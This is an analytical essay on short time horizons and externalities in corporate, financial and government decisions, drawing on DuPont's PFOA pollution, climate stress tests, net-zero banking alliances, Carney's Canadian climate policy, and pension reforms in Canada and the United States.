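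The table shows what a harm of 100, forty years away, is worth preventing to actors who bear different shares of it.

| Share borne | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 20 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 100 | 30.7 | 6.7 |

Prevention is worth its cost in only three of the nine cases. A short time horizon or bearing too little of the harm is enough to block it, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. A company that discounts at 7% won't act even if a court is certain to charge it for the whole harm in forty years. At 3%, prevention makes sense only if the company bears at least about a third of the harm.

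A tax avoids this difficulty for companies because they pay it when they pollute. If the government discounts the harm at 3% and charges 30.7 now, even a company that looks one year ahead will spend 10 to avoid the tax. But a government that discounts at 7% would charge only 6.7, and the company would rather pay that than spend 10. The tax therefore works only if the government takes the distant future seriously. Roe largely accepts this, and calls society "short-term and foolish" about such harms even though individual companies are merely selfish. His argument that the stock market's time horizon isn't to blame is much stronger than any similar argument about the government's.

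### What DuPont's numbers show

Roe's main example is DuPont, an American chemical company with a reputation for long-term thinking. For six decades it released PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, around its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision DuPont's executives made in May 1984. By then the company knew that PFOA was toxic, built up in human blood, and had reached the local drinking water.

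An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate that leaves out damage to the environment. DuPont didn't build the incinerator and later more than doubled production.

It eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, mostly in 2005 and 2017. To find what those payments were worth in 1984, the researchers discounted them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, and got about $100 million. The incinerator therefore made sense for shareholders only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%.

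Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance lower, because the case against DuPont succeeded through a run of luck. For example, a family connection led farmers whose cattle had died to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. They list four such unlikely events, and note that four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6% of the time. This is the weakest part of their argument, because DuPont might have faced justice by some other route, and the odds of this one therefore understate the risk. People inside the company were already calling PFOA its "number one legal issue".

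The case mostly supports Roe. He points out that someone who held DuPont's shares for all sixty years still made money from the pollution, so a longer horizon would not have stopped it. But the delay also mattered, because if the payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have made sense at any chance above 7.4% of having to make them.

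DuPont could benefit from the delay without being short-sighted, since anyone could have earned a similar return on government debt. The penalties didn't grow enough to make up for the wait. Shapira and Zingales want courts to charge polluters compound interest from the date the victims' claims arise. This would remove the reward for delay even if executives were no more patient.

Delay also helps companies avoid paying at all. After several decades a company may no longer exist, or the legal deadline for suing may have passed. Victims may also struggle to prove what made them ill, as when someone with lung disease both worked with asbestos and smoked. Roe counts these as ways of pushing costs onto others rather than as problems of time horizon. That is fair, but the slowness of the harm makes its costs easier to push onto others.

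A company that expects others to bear a harm also has a reason not to learn about it. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Better disclosure rules would have achieved little unless they had also required the company to do the research.

Scandals can make pollution look more short-sighted than it is. Roe imagines a thousand companies that each gain $1 million at other people's expense. One of them has to pay $50 million when the truth comes out. Newspapers write about that company and not the other 999, and everyone concludes that it sacrificed its future for a quick profit. But each company faced an expected penalty of only $50,000, so the decision was profitable on average over any horizon.

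### Are future people outsiders?

Whether a harm falls on "someone else" depends on whom we treat as a single actor. A chief executive who neglects maintenance and leaves in three years hurts the company's future. This is short-termism if we treat the company as the actor, but if we treat her as the actor, her successor bears the cost. Paying her in shares that she can't sell for ten years would help with maintenance. It would do little about pollution unless the company was likely to pay for it eventually, as Roe notes, because otherwise the pollution wouldn't lower the share price.

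The same ambiguity arises with whole generations. When Carney spoke of "imposing a cost on future generations", he was describing an externality that harms people who live later. Roe agrees that this is an externality, since people not yet born take no part in today's markets and have no vote. On this view, the tragedy of the horizon is much closer to the tragedy of the commons than Carney implied by contrasting them.

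Future people are unusual outsiders, though, because they can't sue or bargain with anyone alive now, whereas DuPont's neighbours could sue once they found out about the pollution. People today have to decide how much future people's losses count, and in a cost-benefit calculation that depends largely on the discount rate. For harms more than a human lifetime away, choosing a time horizon is therefore almost the same as deciding whether to count the victims.

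The forty-year example falls in between. Someone who is thirty today will probably live to suffer the harm, but someone who is seventy will not. A society that refuses to spend the 10 is being impatient on behalf of its younger members and shifting a burden from its older members to everyone else.

### Can investors who own everything take the cost back?

An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock-market index, so it owns part of both the companies that pollute and the companies that suffer from pollution. In *The Future of Disclosure*, Coffee (2021) expects such "universal" shareholders to resist companies that push costs onto other companies.

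Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, estimates what BlackRock, a giant fund manager, might gain by forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If their share prices fell by 20% as a result, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. Using an economic model of climate damage, Condon calculates that it would avoid $9.7 billion of damage across its portfolio, even after discounting at 7% a year.

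By this calculation, profit-seeking investors can have a reason to restrain a polluter. But Condon calls it an oversimplification, and it leaves little room for error. Roe warns that companies outside the index could take over the business that Exxon and Chevron gave up. If those companies' emissions replaced more than about 35% of the cut, BlackRock would lose money.

Index funds also own little in the places where climate change will do the most damage. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) studied thirty of BlackRock's largest funds. India, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East have 52% of the world's people but provide 8% of the revenue of the companies in those funds. Tallarita estimates that the funds bear less than half as much climate damage as they would if their companies' revenue matched the world economy. The same adjustment would reduce the $9.7 billion in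 Condon's example to less than $4.9 billion, which is below the cost. The fraction is uncertain because it relies on an estimate that places an especially large share of the damage in poor countries.

Even a willing fund may not be able to make a polluter change. In one global index, 61% of the coal, oil and gas companies by value have an insider, such as a government, that owns more than a fifth of the shares. Universal owners may therefore reduce some harms that one large listed company does to others, but they are a poor substitute for a carbon tax. Roe argues that if they succeed, it will be because they bear more of the cost, not because they hold their shares for longer.

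### When patience helps people cooperate

A longer horizon can directly reduce an externality in one situation, when the same parties keep dealing with each other. Each may avoid harming the others now because it fears they will retaliate later, and this threat matters more to an actor who cares about the future.

Suppose two farms share an underground water supply. Each earns £3 million a year if both limit their pumping and £1 million if neither does. A farm that secretly pumps more while the other limits its pumping earns £5 million. Each farm plans to limit its pumping until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then to pump freely for ever. Compared with limiting its pumping, a farm that cheats therefore gains £2 million a year until the other finds out, and loses £2 million a year from then on.

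If cheating is discovered after a year, a farm does better by being honest as long as its discount rate is below 100%, so even a very impatient farmer will cooperate. If discovery takes ten years, perhaps because the victim blames dry weather, the rate must be below about 7.2%. If it takes 33 years, the time between DuPont's 1984 decision and its largest settlement, the rate must be below about 2.1%. So when a harm is slow to show, whether cooperation lasts can depend on how patient the parties are.

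This is an exception to the claim that horizons don't matter when others bear the harm, but it applies only where the victims can identify who harmed them and retaliate. DuPont's neighbours could do neither for decades, and future generations can never retaliate, however patient everyone is. Shapira and Zingales similarly find that reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails to when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

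### Which harms are which?

Neglected maintenance inside a company is mainly a time-horizon problem, because the company itself pays for the repairs later. The same is true of a city's neglected flood defences, as long as most residents stay. In these cases, tying pay to longer-term results or protecting the maintenance budget could help even without a new tax.

Industrial pollution such as DuPont's is mainly a problem of who bears the cost, made worse by delay. Roe puts reckless banking in the same group. A banker whose bets earn her $1 million in most years, but occasionally cost the economy $1 trillion, will keep making them even if her bank pays her in shares over the long run, because she and the bank bear only a small fraction of the loss. He favors paying bankers partly in fixed pensions that shrink if the bank fails, and cites studies in which banks that did so fared better in the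 2008 crisis. But bankers have to hold these pensions for years, so the remedy works partly by lengthening their horizon.

Both the time horizon and who bears the cost contribute to climate change. A longer horizon would give companies more reason to cut their emissions if they expect to pay for them one day. If a government announces a carbon tax that starts in twenty years, only a company that looks that far ahead will prepare for it now. Without such a tax, looking ahead gives a company little reason to change.

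Governments face the same double problem, because most of the damage from one country's emissions falls abroad. Tallarita cites three estimates of the United States' share of global climate damage, ranging from 0.6% to 15%. Even if the share is 15%, an American government that counted only harm to its own citizens would need a discount rate of about 1% a year or less to justify spending 10 now to prevent a global harm of 100 in forty years. At 3%, preventing the American share of that harm would be worth 4.6 today, so the government would not spend the 10.

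An agreement with other countries could change that result, and patience may help here. Countries deal with each other repeatedly and can estimate each other's emissions fairly quickly, so they are better placed than DuPont's neighbours to notice cheating. Retaliation is awkward, though, because a country that responds by emitting more also harms itself.

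## What happened when finance tried to lengthen its horizon?

The decade after Carney's 2015 speech came close to testing whether ignorance was the main obstacle to changing lending and investment. Banks, investors and regulators largely accepted the warning about climate change and collected far more information about it, so if ignorance had been the main obstacle, lending and investment should have changed. Companies and banks reported much more, but researchers have found only small effects on lending and almost none on emissions. Because clean energy also became cheaper over the same years, the best evidence comes from comparing banks that joined the new schemes with banks that did not.

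### More information

In December 2015, the Financial Stability Board set up the industry-led group Carney had asked for, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017, the TCFD published voluntary recommendations for companies to explain how climate change and climate policy might affect their business. Carney hoped that better pricing of climate risk would also encourage cleaner technology and bolder government policy.

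EDHEC Climate Institute's *From the Tragedy of the Horizon to the Tragicomedy of Climate Disclosure* credits the task force with making climate reports far more common and easier to compare, and with inspiring compulsory rules around the world. In *Jakob Thomä on… the tragedy of the Tragedy of the Horizons speech*, Thomä agrees that the data have improved but doubts that investors can yet compare the future plans of a meaningful sample of companies.

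Emissions kept rising, though more slowly. In *The Paris Agreement ten years later*, Broeders and Mongelli cite a projection that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Total human-caused emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the latest decade, compared with 1.9% a year between 2005 and 2014. EDHEC Climate Institute attributes this slowdown mainly to more efficient energy use, partly to cheap renewables, and only a little to disclosure.

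### How a stress test reaches thirty years ahead

In 2017 a group of central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). It publishes scenarios that combine possible paths for carbon prices, energy use, temperature and economic output. In some, governments act early and gradually, and in others they wait and then act abruptly. Supervisors use scenarios like these in climate stress tests.

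An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank has enough *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to get through a severe recession lasting a few years. If the bank would run short, the supervisor can make it raise more capital or pay smaller dividends.

In a climate stress test, the supervisor gives each bank a scenario, and the bank estimates how the scenario would affect its borrowers' profits, how many of them would fail to repay, and how much the bank would lose. The test has to cover a much longer period than an ordinary one. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise covered thirty years, and in one scenario the Bank moved damage expected between 2050 and 2080 forward into that period.

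Most loans end long before the scenario does. Supervisors can get around this problem by telling banks to assume they keep making the same kinds of loans throughout.

Suppose a bank lends £100 million to a cement company for five years, and the test assumes that it renews the loan in years 5 and 10. In year 13 of the scenario, a steep carbon price raises the company's chance of default from 1% to 11%. The bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default, so its expected loss rises by £4 million. But the current loan ends in year 5, so the extra loss would fall on a loan the bank has not made yet, and the bank can avoid it by refusing to renew.

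Climate tests rarely change how much capital a bank must hold, mainly because capital rules are meant to cover losses on the loans a bank already has, generally over the next year. A possible loss in year 13 hardly counts. The methods are also new and the data poor, so supervisors are reluctant to base binding requirements on the results. The losses can also look manageable when banks spread them over decades. In 2022 the Bank of England put them at roughly 10% to 15% of annual profits on average, and it had already said that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements.

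The bank's reasoning is sound about its own safety. If it stops lending to the cement company in year 10, it avoids the loss. But if another lender takes its place, the company emits as much as before.

### Did the tests change lending?

Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, followed the 230 largest listed European banks from 2017 to 2022. Supervisors ran climate stress tests on 55 of them, and the other 175 served as a comparison group. Banks that did badly faced no extra capital requirements as a result of the tests, and supervisors published only combined results, so no bank faced public embarrassment.

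The researchers scored each bank's reports on 35 kinds of climate information. The average tested bank added about 12 items, an increase of 160% and twice as many as untested banks added. But about half of the tested banks accounted for the whole difference, and the other half disclosed no more than untested banks did. The banks that disclosed more tended to already have a record of climate commitments, face questions from investors, or have more to lose from climate policy.

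Bischof and colleagues then looked at more than 66,000 companies that borrowed from these banks. On average, the tests had no detectable effect on how much the companies borrowed. But companies with high emissions whose banks had greatly increased their disclosure received less long-term credit, and their sales and assets grew more slowly. The remaining tested banks, however, shifted towards longer loans, and the researchers concluded that some borrowing had moved to less committed and less tightly regulated lenders.

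*Climate stress tests, bank lending and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and Schaeck, 2023) examined the French supervisor's pilot exercise and found instead that participating banks lent *more* to high-emitting companies, but at higher interest rates. The borrowers made more promises to cut emissions, yet their direct emissions did not fall. A more positive version, updated in September 2026, reports that participating banks also increased lending for green purposes and that their credit helped borrowers improve their environmental performance.

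These results can be reconciled, because a bank that learns more about a polluting borrower may lend less or may accept the risk at a higher price. Lending more to a polluter can also help the climate if the money pays for cleaner equipment. But neither study shows that stress tests have produced the general fall in emissions that Carney hoped they would help bring about.

### The net-zero alliances

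The alliances asked for commitments as well as information. In 2021 Carney launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella group whose members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. According to Carbon Tracker, it had more than 450 members in 45 countries, with $130 trillion in assets. This widely repeated figure was the total the members managed, not money set aside for clean energy.

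Its banking arm, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, required banks to set targets for 2030 or sooner within 18 months of joining. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether membership changed what banks did, using European Central Bank records of almost every sizeable company loan in the euro area. A bank can reduce the emissions it finances by lending less to polluters or by continuing to lend while pressing them to become cleaner, and the study looked for both.

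Researchers compared members' lending to the industries these banks had promised to clean up with their lending to other industries, then compared that gap with the same gap at banks outside the alliance. They found no sign of a cut, and their margin of error rules out one larger than 2.6%. Interest rates did not change either, and members' financing of renewable power grew no faster than other banks'. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their emissions did not fall relative to other companies'.

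Membership did have one clear benefit for the banks. Their scores from MSCI, which rates businesses on environmental and social issues, improved substantially after they joined.

The alliance was only three years old when the paper appeared, and banks need time to change whom they lend to, so some of the 2030 targets might still have had an effect. But a bank can change the interest rate on new loans almost at once, and members had not done even that. Earlier research is mixed on whether banks in general have pulled back from polluters, with some studies finding cuts in lending to coal mining. The result is therefore strong evidence against the effectiveness of the alliance's pledges, but weaker evidence about climate-minded lending as a whole.

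### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Terra Daily's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the banking alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. It began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. According to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025), some American politicians alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The remaining members voted to close the alliance, and it ceased operations on 3 October 2025.

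The equivalent group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left, as ESG Dive (2025) reported. In October it dropped the requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Among central banks, the Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, saying the network's work had gone beyond the Fed's legal mandate.

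Politics may have been more an excuse than a reason for banks to leave the climate alliances. Researchers who interviewed more than 80 people from financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies argue in Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the alliances "never made much business sense". The lending data fit this explanation. If joining had not changed a bank's business, the bank had little to lose by leaving.

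Disclosure rules weakened too, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule after removing the most controversial parts. It put the rule on hold within a month because of lawsuits, and in early 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court. The European Union had enacted a much broader reporting law in 2022. By the end of 2025, its lawmakers had agreed to exempt a large share of the companies covered and reduce what the rest must report. They also agreed to drop the requirement that large companies draw up plans for moving to a low-carbon economy.

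### Why did so little change?

Some critics think the approach rested on a mistake. Lisa Sachs, who directs a Columbia University centre on sustainable investment, argues in Eco-Business' *The real tragedy of the horizon* that a danger to the planet differs from a danger to a bank. Financial institutions respond to losses they might suffer themselves, and often the cheapest response is to sell the asset or raise the price. She cites the manager of Norway's national oil fund, which estimated that current climate policies put 19% of the present value of its American shares at risk, but said that its mandate limited what it could do about this. Thomä makes a similar point about incentives, arguing that measuring a long-term risk does not make anyone manage it.

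The cement loan supports this view, because the bank can see the risk and still has no reason to reduce emissions. Better information may even do harm, for example if it leads insurers to stop covering a town, which leaves the town no safer from floods. Barmes, Feyertag and colleagues (2026), in a ten-year review of central banks' climate policies, consider the focus on financial risk a useful start, but warn that markets may penalize people and businesses that are highly exposed to climate change and unable to do anything about it.

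EDHEC Climate Institute gives a more flattering explanation of the retreat, in which disclosure was starting to put real pressure on fossil-fuel companies, so they and their allies organised to stop it. Some evidence supports this, since high-emitting borrowers did lose long-term credit from the most committed banks. Companies may also fight a rule because of what it could lead to, even if it has affected them little so far. But a backlash is weak evidence that a policy worked. The parties that weakened these rules won elections for many reasons, and the most prominent alliance collapsed without having changed its members' lending.

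EDHEC Climate Institute and Carbon Tracker agree that government policy was the main thing missing. Members of Carney's Glasgow alliance had made their promises on the condition that governments would adopt supportive policies, many of which never came. Governments passed disclosure laws, but fossil-fuel subsidies continued and most carbon prices stayed too low to change behaviour. The disclosure laws may even have made it easier for governments to avoid doing more, because ministers could point to them as proof of action.

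This is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for why well-informed banks and companies still found pollution profitable. It also fits Roe's argument that a longer horizon does little while other people bear the harm. But the alliances might have failed even if governments had done more. Sastry and colleagues measured emissions at companies that already had to pay the European Union's carbon price, and even there a bank's pledge made no detectable difference. Carbon pricing may reduce emissions without any help from the alliances.

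Broeders and Mongelli give the familiar explanation that governments did so little about climate change because climate policy has immediate costs for particular groups, while its benefits are spread thinly and arrive late. Carney has faced this problem himself as prime minister of Canada since March 2025.

### Carney and the political cycle

Carney signed an order ending Canada's consumer carbon charge on his first day in office, according to a *Newsweek* passage quoted in *Is Carney the world's second largest "Climate Heretic?"* (Peltz, 2026). He led his party to an election victory the following month. The charge had applied to the fuel people bought, so voters saw the cost whenever they filled their cars. Carney kept the carbon price on heavy industry, which few voters pay directly.

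In November 2025 he signed an agreement with Alberta, the province that produces most of Canada's oil. The agreement set conditions for a new pipeline to the Pacific, and the federal government shelved its planned cap on oil and gas emissions, according to BOE Report's *Canada, Alberta Strike Sweeping Energy and Infrastructure Pact* (2025). Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister, resigned from the cabinet, and two members of the government's climate advisory body quit.

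A follow-up agreement in May 2026 set out the details. The Canadian Prime Minister's office described a pipeline that would carry at least a million barrels a day to Asian markets. Its construction depends on Pathways, a carbon-capture project meant to prevent 16 million tonnes of emissions a year. The headline carbon price for Alberta's industry would reach C$115 a tonne in 2030 and C$140 in 2040. Under the previous federal schedule, it would have reached C$170 in 2030.

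Carney's defence is that the old price was mostly nominal. Companies can meet their obligations by buying credits, which were so plentiful that they sold for C$40 a tonne when the federal headline price was C$110, according to a background note from the prime minister's office. The agreement aims to raise the credit price to C$130 by 2040, with a minimum price from 2030. After adjusting for fourteen years of 2% inflation, that would still be more than double today's credit price.

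The agreement also gives future politicians a financial reason to keep the policy, which neither the disclosure rules nor the net-zero pledges did. The two governments will guarantee the value of credits for 75 million tonnes of emissions cuts and pay companies the difference if the market price falls short. If a later government let the price fall C$50 below the guaranteed level, the bill could reach C$3.75 billion.

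Critics doubt that the price will rise as planned. BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026) reports that the Canadian Climate Institute, a research group, found that the agreement's benefits would be "minimal" and would not make up for the prospect of more oil production. The agreement also relaxed the limits on how much industry may emit before paying, which the institute expects to keep credits too cheap. In July, Alberta, the federal government and the five largest oil-sands companies signed a further agreement, which the Government of Alberta's *Major milestone for oilsands production and Pathways* (2026) presents as a step towards doubling the province's oil production.

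Pathways would also deal with only a small part of the pipeline's effect on the climate. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a million barrels a day would release nearly 160 million tonnes a year, ten times what Pathways is meant to capture. The net increase would be smaller, because some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere. Countries count emissions where the fuel is burned, so most of the emissions from this oil would not appear in Canada's total.

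Beer's *Ex-Minister, International Think Tanks Scorch Carney Government’s Climate Performance* (2026) reported that, in the run-up to the 2026 climate summit, Carney's government was still asserting that Canada was on track to meet its Paris agreement commitments. On 3 December, Carney conceded that Canada would miss its 2030 target. ABC News' *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan* (2026) reports that he expects emissions to be about a quarter below their 2005 level, while the target was a cut of 40% to 45%.

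Carney argued that the previous government had relied too much on bans and regulations and too little on investment. He also pointed to President Trump's trade war and an unstable world in which countries care more about secure and affordable energy. His new plan would double Canada's electricity grid by 2050, and he said that wider use of electricity could cut emissions by about 250 million tonnes, a third of today's total. In *Carney confirms Canada will miss 2030 climate targets* (Blanchfield, 2026), Rick Smith, head of the Canadian Climate Institute, said that these were the right priorities but that Carney needed a credible path to net zero, which the abandoned targets were meant to provide. The veteran British environmentalist Porritt, in a furious essay titled *Mark Carney*, accuses Carney of betrayal and sees early signs of it in the 2015 speech's preference for voluntary measures.

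Carney can hardly have been unaware of the tragedy of the horizon, so his record shows that understanding the problem does not free a politician from it. His record can't show how much elections were to blame. He ended a visible charge just before a vote, as the electoral explanation predicts, but a trade war with Canada's largest customer might have led even a government with no election to fight to seek new buyers for its oil.

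The pipeline also suggests that Carney can look past the next election, due by October 2029. His government does not expect to issue the conditions for building it until September 2027, so most of the revenue would come after the election. Carney is willing to wait years for a project whose profits go to Canadians, but most of the damage from burning its oil will fall on people in other countries and later generations.

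## When have governments acted early on a slow problem?

In June 2026 Carney's government cut Canadians' contributions to their public pension. It could afford the cut because politicians had raised contributions steeply in the late 1990s, when the pension fund was almost twenty years from running out. Governments rarely act that far ahead, and the political scientist Alan Jacobs has tried to explain why some do.

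In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) compares the history of pension policy in four countries and finds that a policy investment depends on three conditions. Politicians need some protection from angry voters, such as a divided opposition or a crisis that makes the cost easy to justify. They need confidence in the return, because the effects of a policy decades from now are hard to predict. And they need the institutional capacity to make organised groups, such as employers and trade unions, accept a cost.

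*The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) argues that institutions that give many people a veto can make investment more likely, even though this third condition seems to favour strong governments. Organised groups follow the distant future more closely than most voters do, so they have reason to want a slow problem solved, but each would rather make someone else pay. A group whose allies control the government can usually arrange this. If its opponents can block the plan, it has to choose between paying now and facing something worse later.

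Jacobs uses Britain in 1986 as an example of a strong government that didn't invest. Margaret Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition. Her ministers proposed to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and make everyone save in a private one. This would have saved £26 billion a year by 2033, but many employers would have had to pay an extra 3% of wages straight away. Employers objected, and because unions and welfare groups had no power to stop the government, ministers could instead keep the state scheme and cut its future benefits deeply, with most of the cuts delayed. The government had looked nearly fifty years ahead, but it mostly shifted the burden from employers to future pensioners rather than reducing it.

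### Canada acts with seventeen years to spare

The Canada Pension Plan began in 1966 with contributions of 3.6% of earnings, shared between workers and employers, and kept that rate for twenty years. According to the Office of the Chief Actuary's *Actuarial Study No. 19* (2018), contributions had stopped covering pensions by the mid-1980s, and the fund was shrinking by 1993. The chief actuary then projected that it would be empty by 2015. Contributions would have to rise from 5.6% in 1996 to 14.2% by 2030.

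According to Service Canada's *1998 Changes to the Canada Pension Plan (CPP)*, the federal government needed the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, with two-thirds of the population, to change the plan. Ontario's conservative government, which was close to business, wanted to cut benefits and cap contributions at 10%. Quebec's government, which had links to the unions, rejected most cuts. Neither side could make the other bear the full cost, so they agreed to raise contributions quickly and trim benefits a little.

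The reform took effect in January 1998. The contribution rate rose in steps from 6% in 1997 to 9.9% in 2003 and was then meant to stay there. On C$30,000 of earnings above the plan's exemption, a worker and employer together would pay C$2,970 a year at that rate, compared with C$1,680 in 1996 and C$4,260 at the rate projected for 2030.

Politicians also softened the costs. People already drawing a pension lost nothing, and a new formula for later pensioners would have taken about C$6 a month off the average pension of C$383. The government froze the exemption from contributions at the first C$3,500 of earnings. Inflation has reduced its value ever since, so people pay on a slightly larger share of their earnings each year without any minister announcing a rise.

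The reform included safeguards against later neglect. A new board invests the money at arm's length from ministers, and finance ministers must review the plan every three years instead of every five. If the contribution rate is too low and they can't agree what to do, an automatic rule raises contributions and stops pensions from rising with inflation, so the problem is no longer left to the next government.

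The fund grew from C$36 billion in 1997 to C$651 billion at the end of 2024. In 2026 Parliament cut the contribution rate to 9.5%, starting in 2027. Department of Finance Canada's *Legislation passes to implement measures from the Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) lists the cut among its measures to support workers. Someone who earns C$70,000 will save about C$133 a year. The Office of the Chief Actuary's *33rd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan* (2026) calculates that the plan needs at least 9.22% for most of the following decade, so the new rate is still enough. The reform remains in place, but the safety margin that earlier governments built has fallen from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.3, and the fund will be 30% smaller in 2100 than it would have been at the old rate.

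### The United States acts with three months to spare

Congress had already rescued America's Social Security system once, in 1977. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts, while President Carter and many Democrats wanted to use general taxes, which fall more heavily on companies and the rich. Each side blocked the other, so Congress settled on what was then the largest peacetime tax rise in the country's history. Officials expected it to close the funding gap for fifty years, but high inflation and unemployment brought the system close to bankruptcy again within six.

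*Social Security Amendments of 1983*, by Svahn and Ross, describes how politicians first stalled. In 1980 Congress moved tax revenue from the disability fund to the retirement fund, which paid for about one more year of benefits. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed benefit cuts, including lower pensions for people who retired early, which Congress largely ignored. At the end of that year Congress let the funds borrow from one another, which kept pensions secure until June 1983.

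President Reagan appointed a commission on Social Security, with members chosen by both parties. By November 1982 it had agreed unanimously that the system needed $150–200 billion during the 1980s and had a 75-year shortfall of 1.8% of taxable pay, but it had not agreed on a plan. The commission reached a deal in January 1983, and Reagan signed the law on 20 April. Without it, the government could not have paid pensions on time from July.

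Pensioners waited six months longer for their next inflation increase, and those with higher incomes began to pay tax on up to half of their benefits. The combined payroll tax for pensions and disability rose from 10.8% in 1983 to 11.4% in 1984 and 12.4% in 1990, partly because Congress brought forward increases that were already in law. Congress also raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but phased in the change between 2000 and 2027.

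The 1983 Social Security law came late for people already drawing pensions, but it was early for those who would retire after 2010. Projections at the time showed the system staying solvent until about 2060, and for decades payroll taxes brought in far more than pensions cost. Reserves peaked in 2008 at more than three and a half years' worth of spending (Huston and Nuschler, 2022, *Social Security*).

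Those reserves are now running down. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund can pay full pensions only until 2032, after which its income would cover 78% of them. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) puts the date in the last quarter of that year. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their money, they would last until 2034. The 75-year shortfall has reached 4.42% of taxable pay, about two and a half times what it was before the 1983 reform.

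| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reform took effect or became law | January 1998 | April 1983 |
| Time left before the money ran out | About 17 years | Under 3 months |
| Contribution rate before | 5.6% (1996) | 10.8% (1983) |
| Contribution rate after | 9.9% (2003) | 12.4% (1990) |
| Position in 2026 | Solvent, with a rate cut due in 2027 | Retirement fund empty in 2032 |

Part of the difference is luck. The largest reason the American trustees' forecast worsened in 2026 is that they now expect women to have 1.75 children on average rather than 1.9, which means fewer workers to pay for each pension. But Canada's reform was also better designed to cope with bad luck, with an automatic rule and frequent reviews. The American trustees can only warn Congress. They have projected a 75-year shortfall in every annual report since 1984, and Congress has passed no major reform in that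 time. In 2025 it passed a tax law that will reduce the fund's income.

The two countries also saved in different ways. Canada's board buys shares, property and other assets. The American fund lends its reserves to the federal government, and some critics argue that this let Congress borrow more for other purposes. If they are right, the higher payroll taxes Americans paid for decades helped later generations less than one would expect from the size of the reserves. Jacobs notes that economists dispute the critics' argument.

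### Do vetoes really help?

Vetoes explain why politicians in 1977 and 1983 settled on higher Social Security payroll taxes rather than putting the burden on one side, but not when politicians act. The vetoes have stayed much the same since 1983, and each party has used them to block the other's plan. Both parties can tolerate the deadlock while the Social Security cheques still arrive.

Jacobs uses Canada, which acted without a crisis, to answer the obvious rival explanation that crises prompt governments to act. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a single country. Canada also had a milder trigger, an official report that gave the date the fund would run out and the contribution rate people would face.

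Pensions may also be unusually easy to fix early. Actuaries can predict the number of pensioners in thirty years quite well, because most of them are already working. Employers, workers and pensioners all have organisations to defend them. Jacobs accepts that his theory doesn't apply where a slow harm falls on people with no such organisation, and most future victims of climate change have none. In their case, vetoes mainly help the groups that would have to pay for prevention.

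### Central banks

Some governments have tried to solve the problem with a commitment device, a rule or body that makes it hard for later politicians to abandon a long-term plan. The best-known example is an independent central bank. To resist the temptation to create a boom before an election, a government gives control of interest rates to officials with fixed terms and a published target, and gives up the power to overrule them in normal times.

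Britain gave its central bank control of interest rates in May 1997, days after Labour won an election. Investors' forecasts of long-term inflation, which economists infer from the prices of government bonds, soon fell by about half a percentage point. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that powerful opponents of inflation, especially in finance, may be the cause of both low inflation and independent central banks. His objection explains the British result less well, because the country's interest groups stayed the same over those two weeks.

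A later government can undo a central bank's independence in law or in practice. The British Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence with an ordinary vote, whereas changing the European Central Bank's status would require a treaty ratified by every EU country. Turkey's President Erdoğan left his central bank formally independent but dismissed three governors in under two years and pressed for lower interest rates. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though energy prices also contributed.

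Central banks get quick feedback, an advantage that few bodies concerned with slow harms could copy. Inflation figures come out every month, so the public soon learns whether the bank is doing its job. Investors also punish a government within days if it interferes with the bank, whereas no market reacts that fast when a government neglects its groundwater.

### The Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 originally required the country to cut emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero. Ministers must set a limit on emissions for each five-year period about twelve years before it starts. An independent committee recommends the limits and reports every year on progress, and the government must reply.

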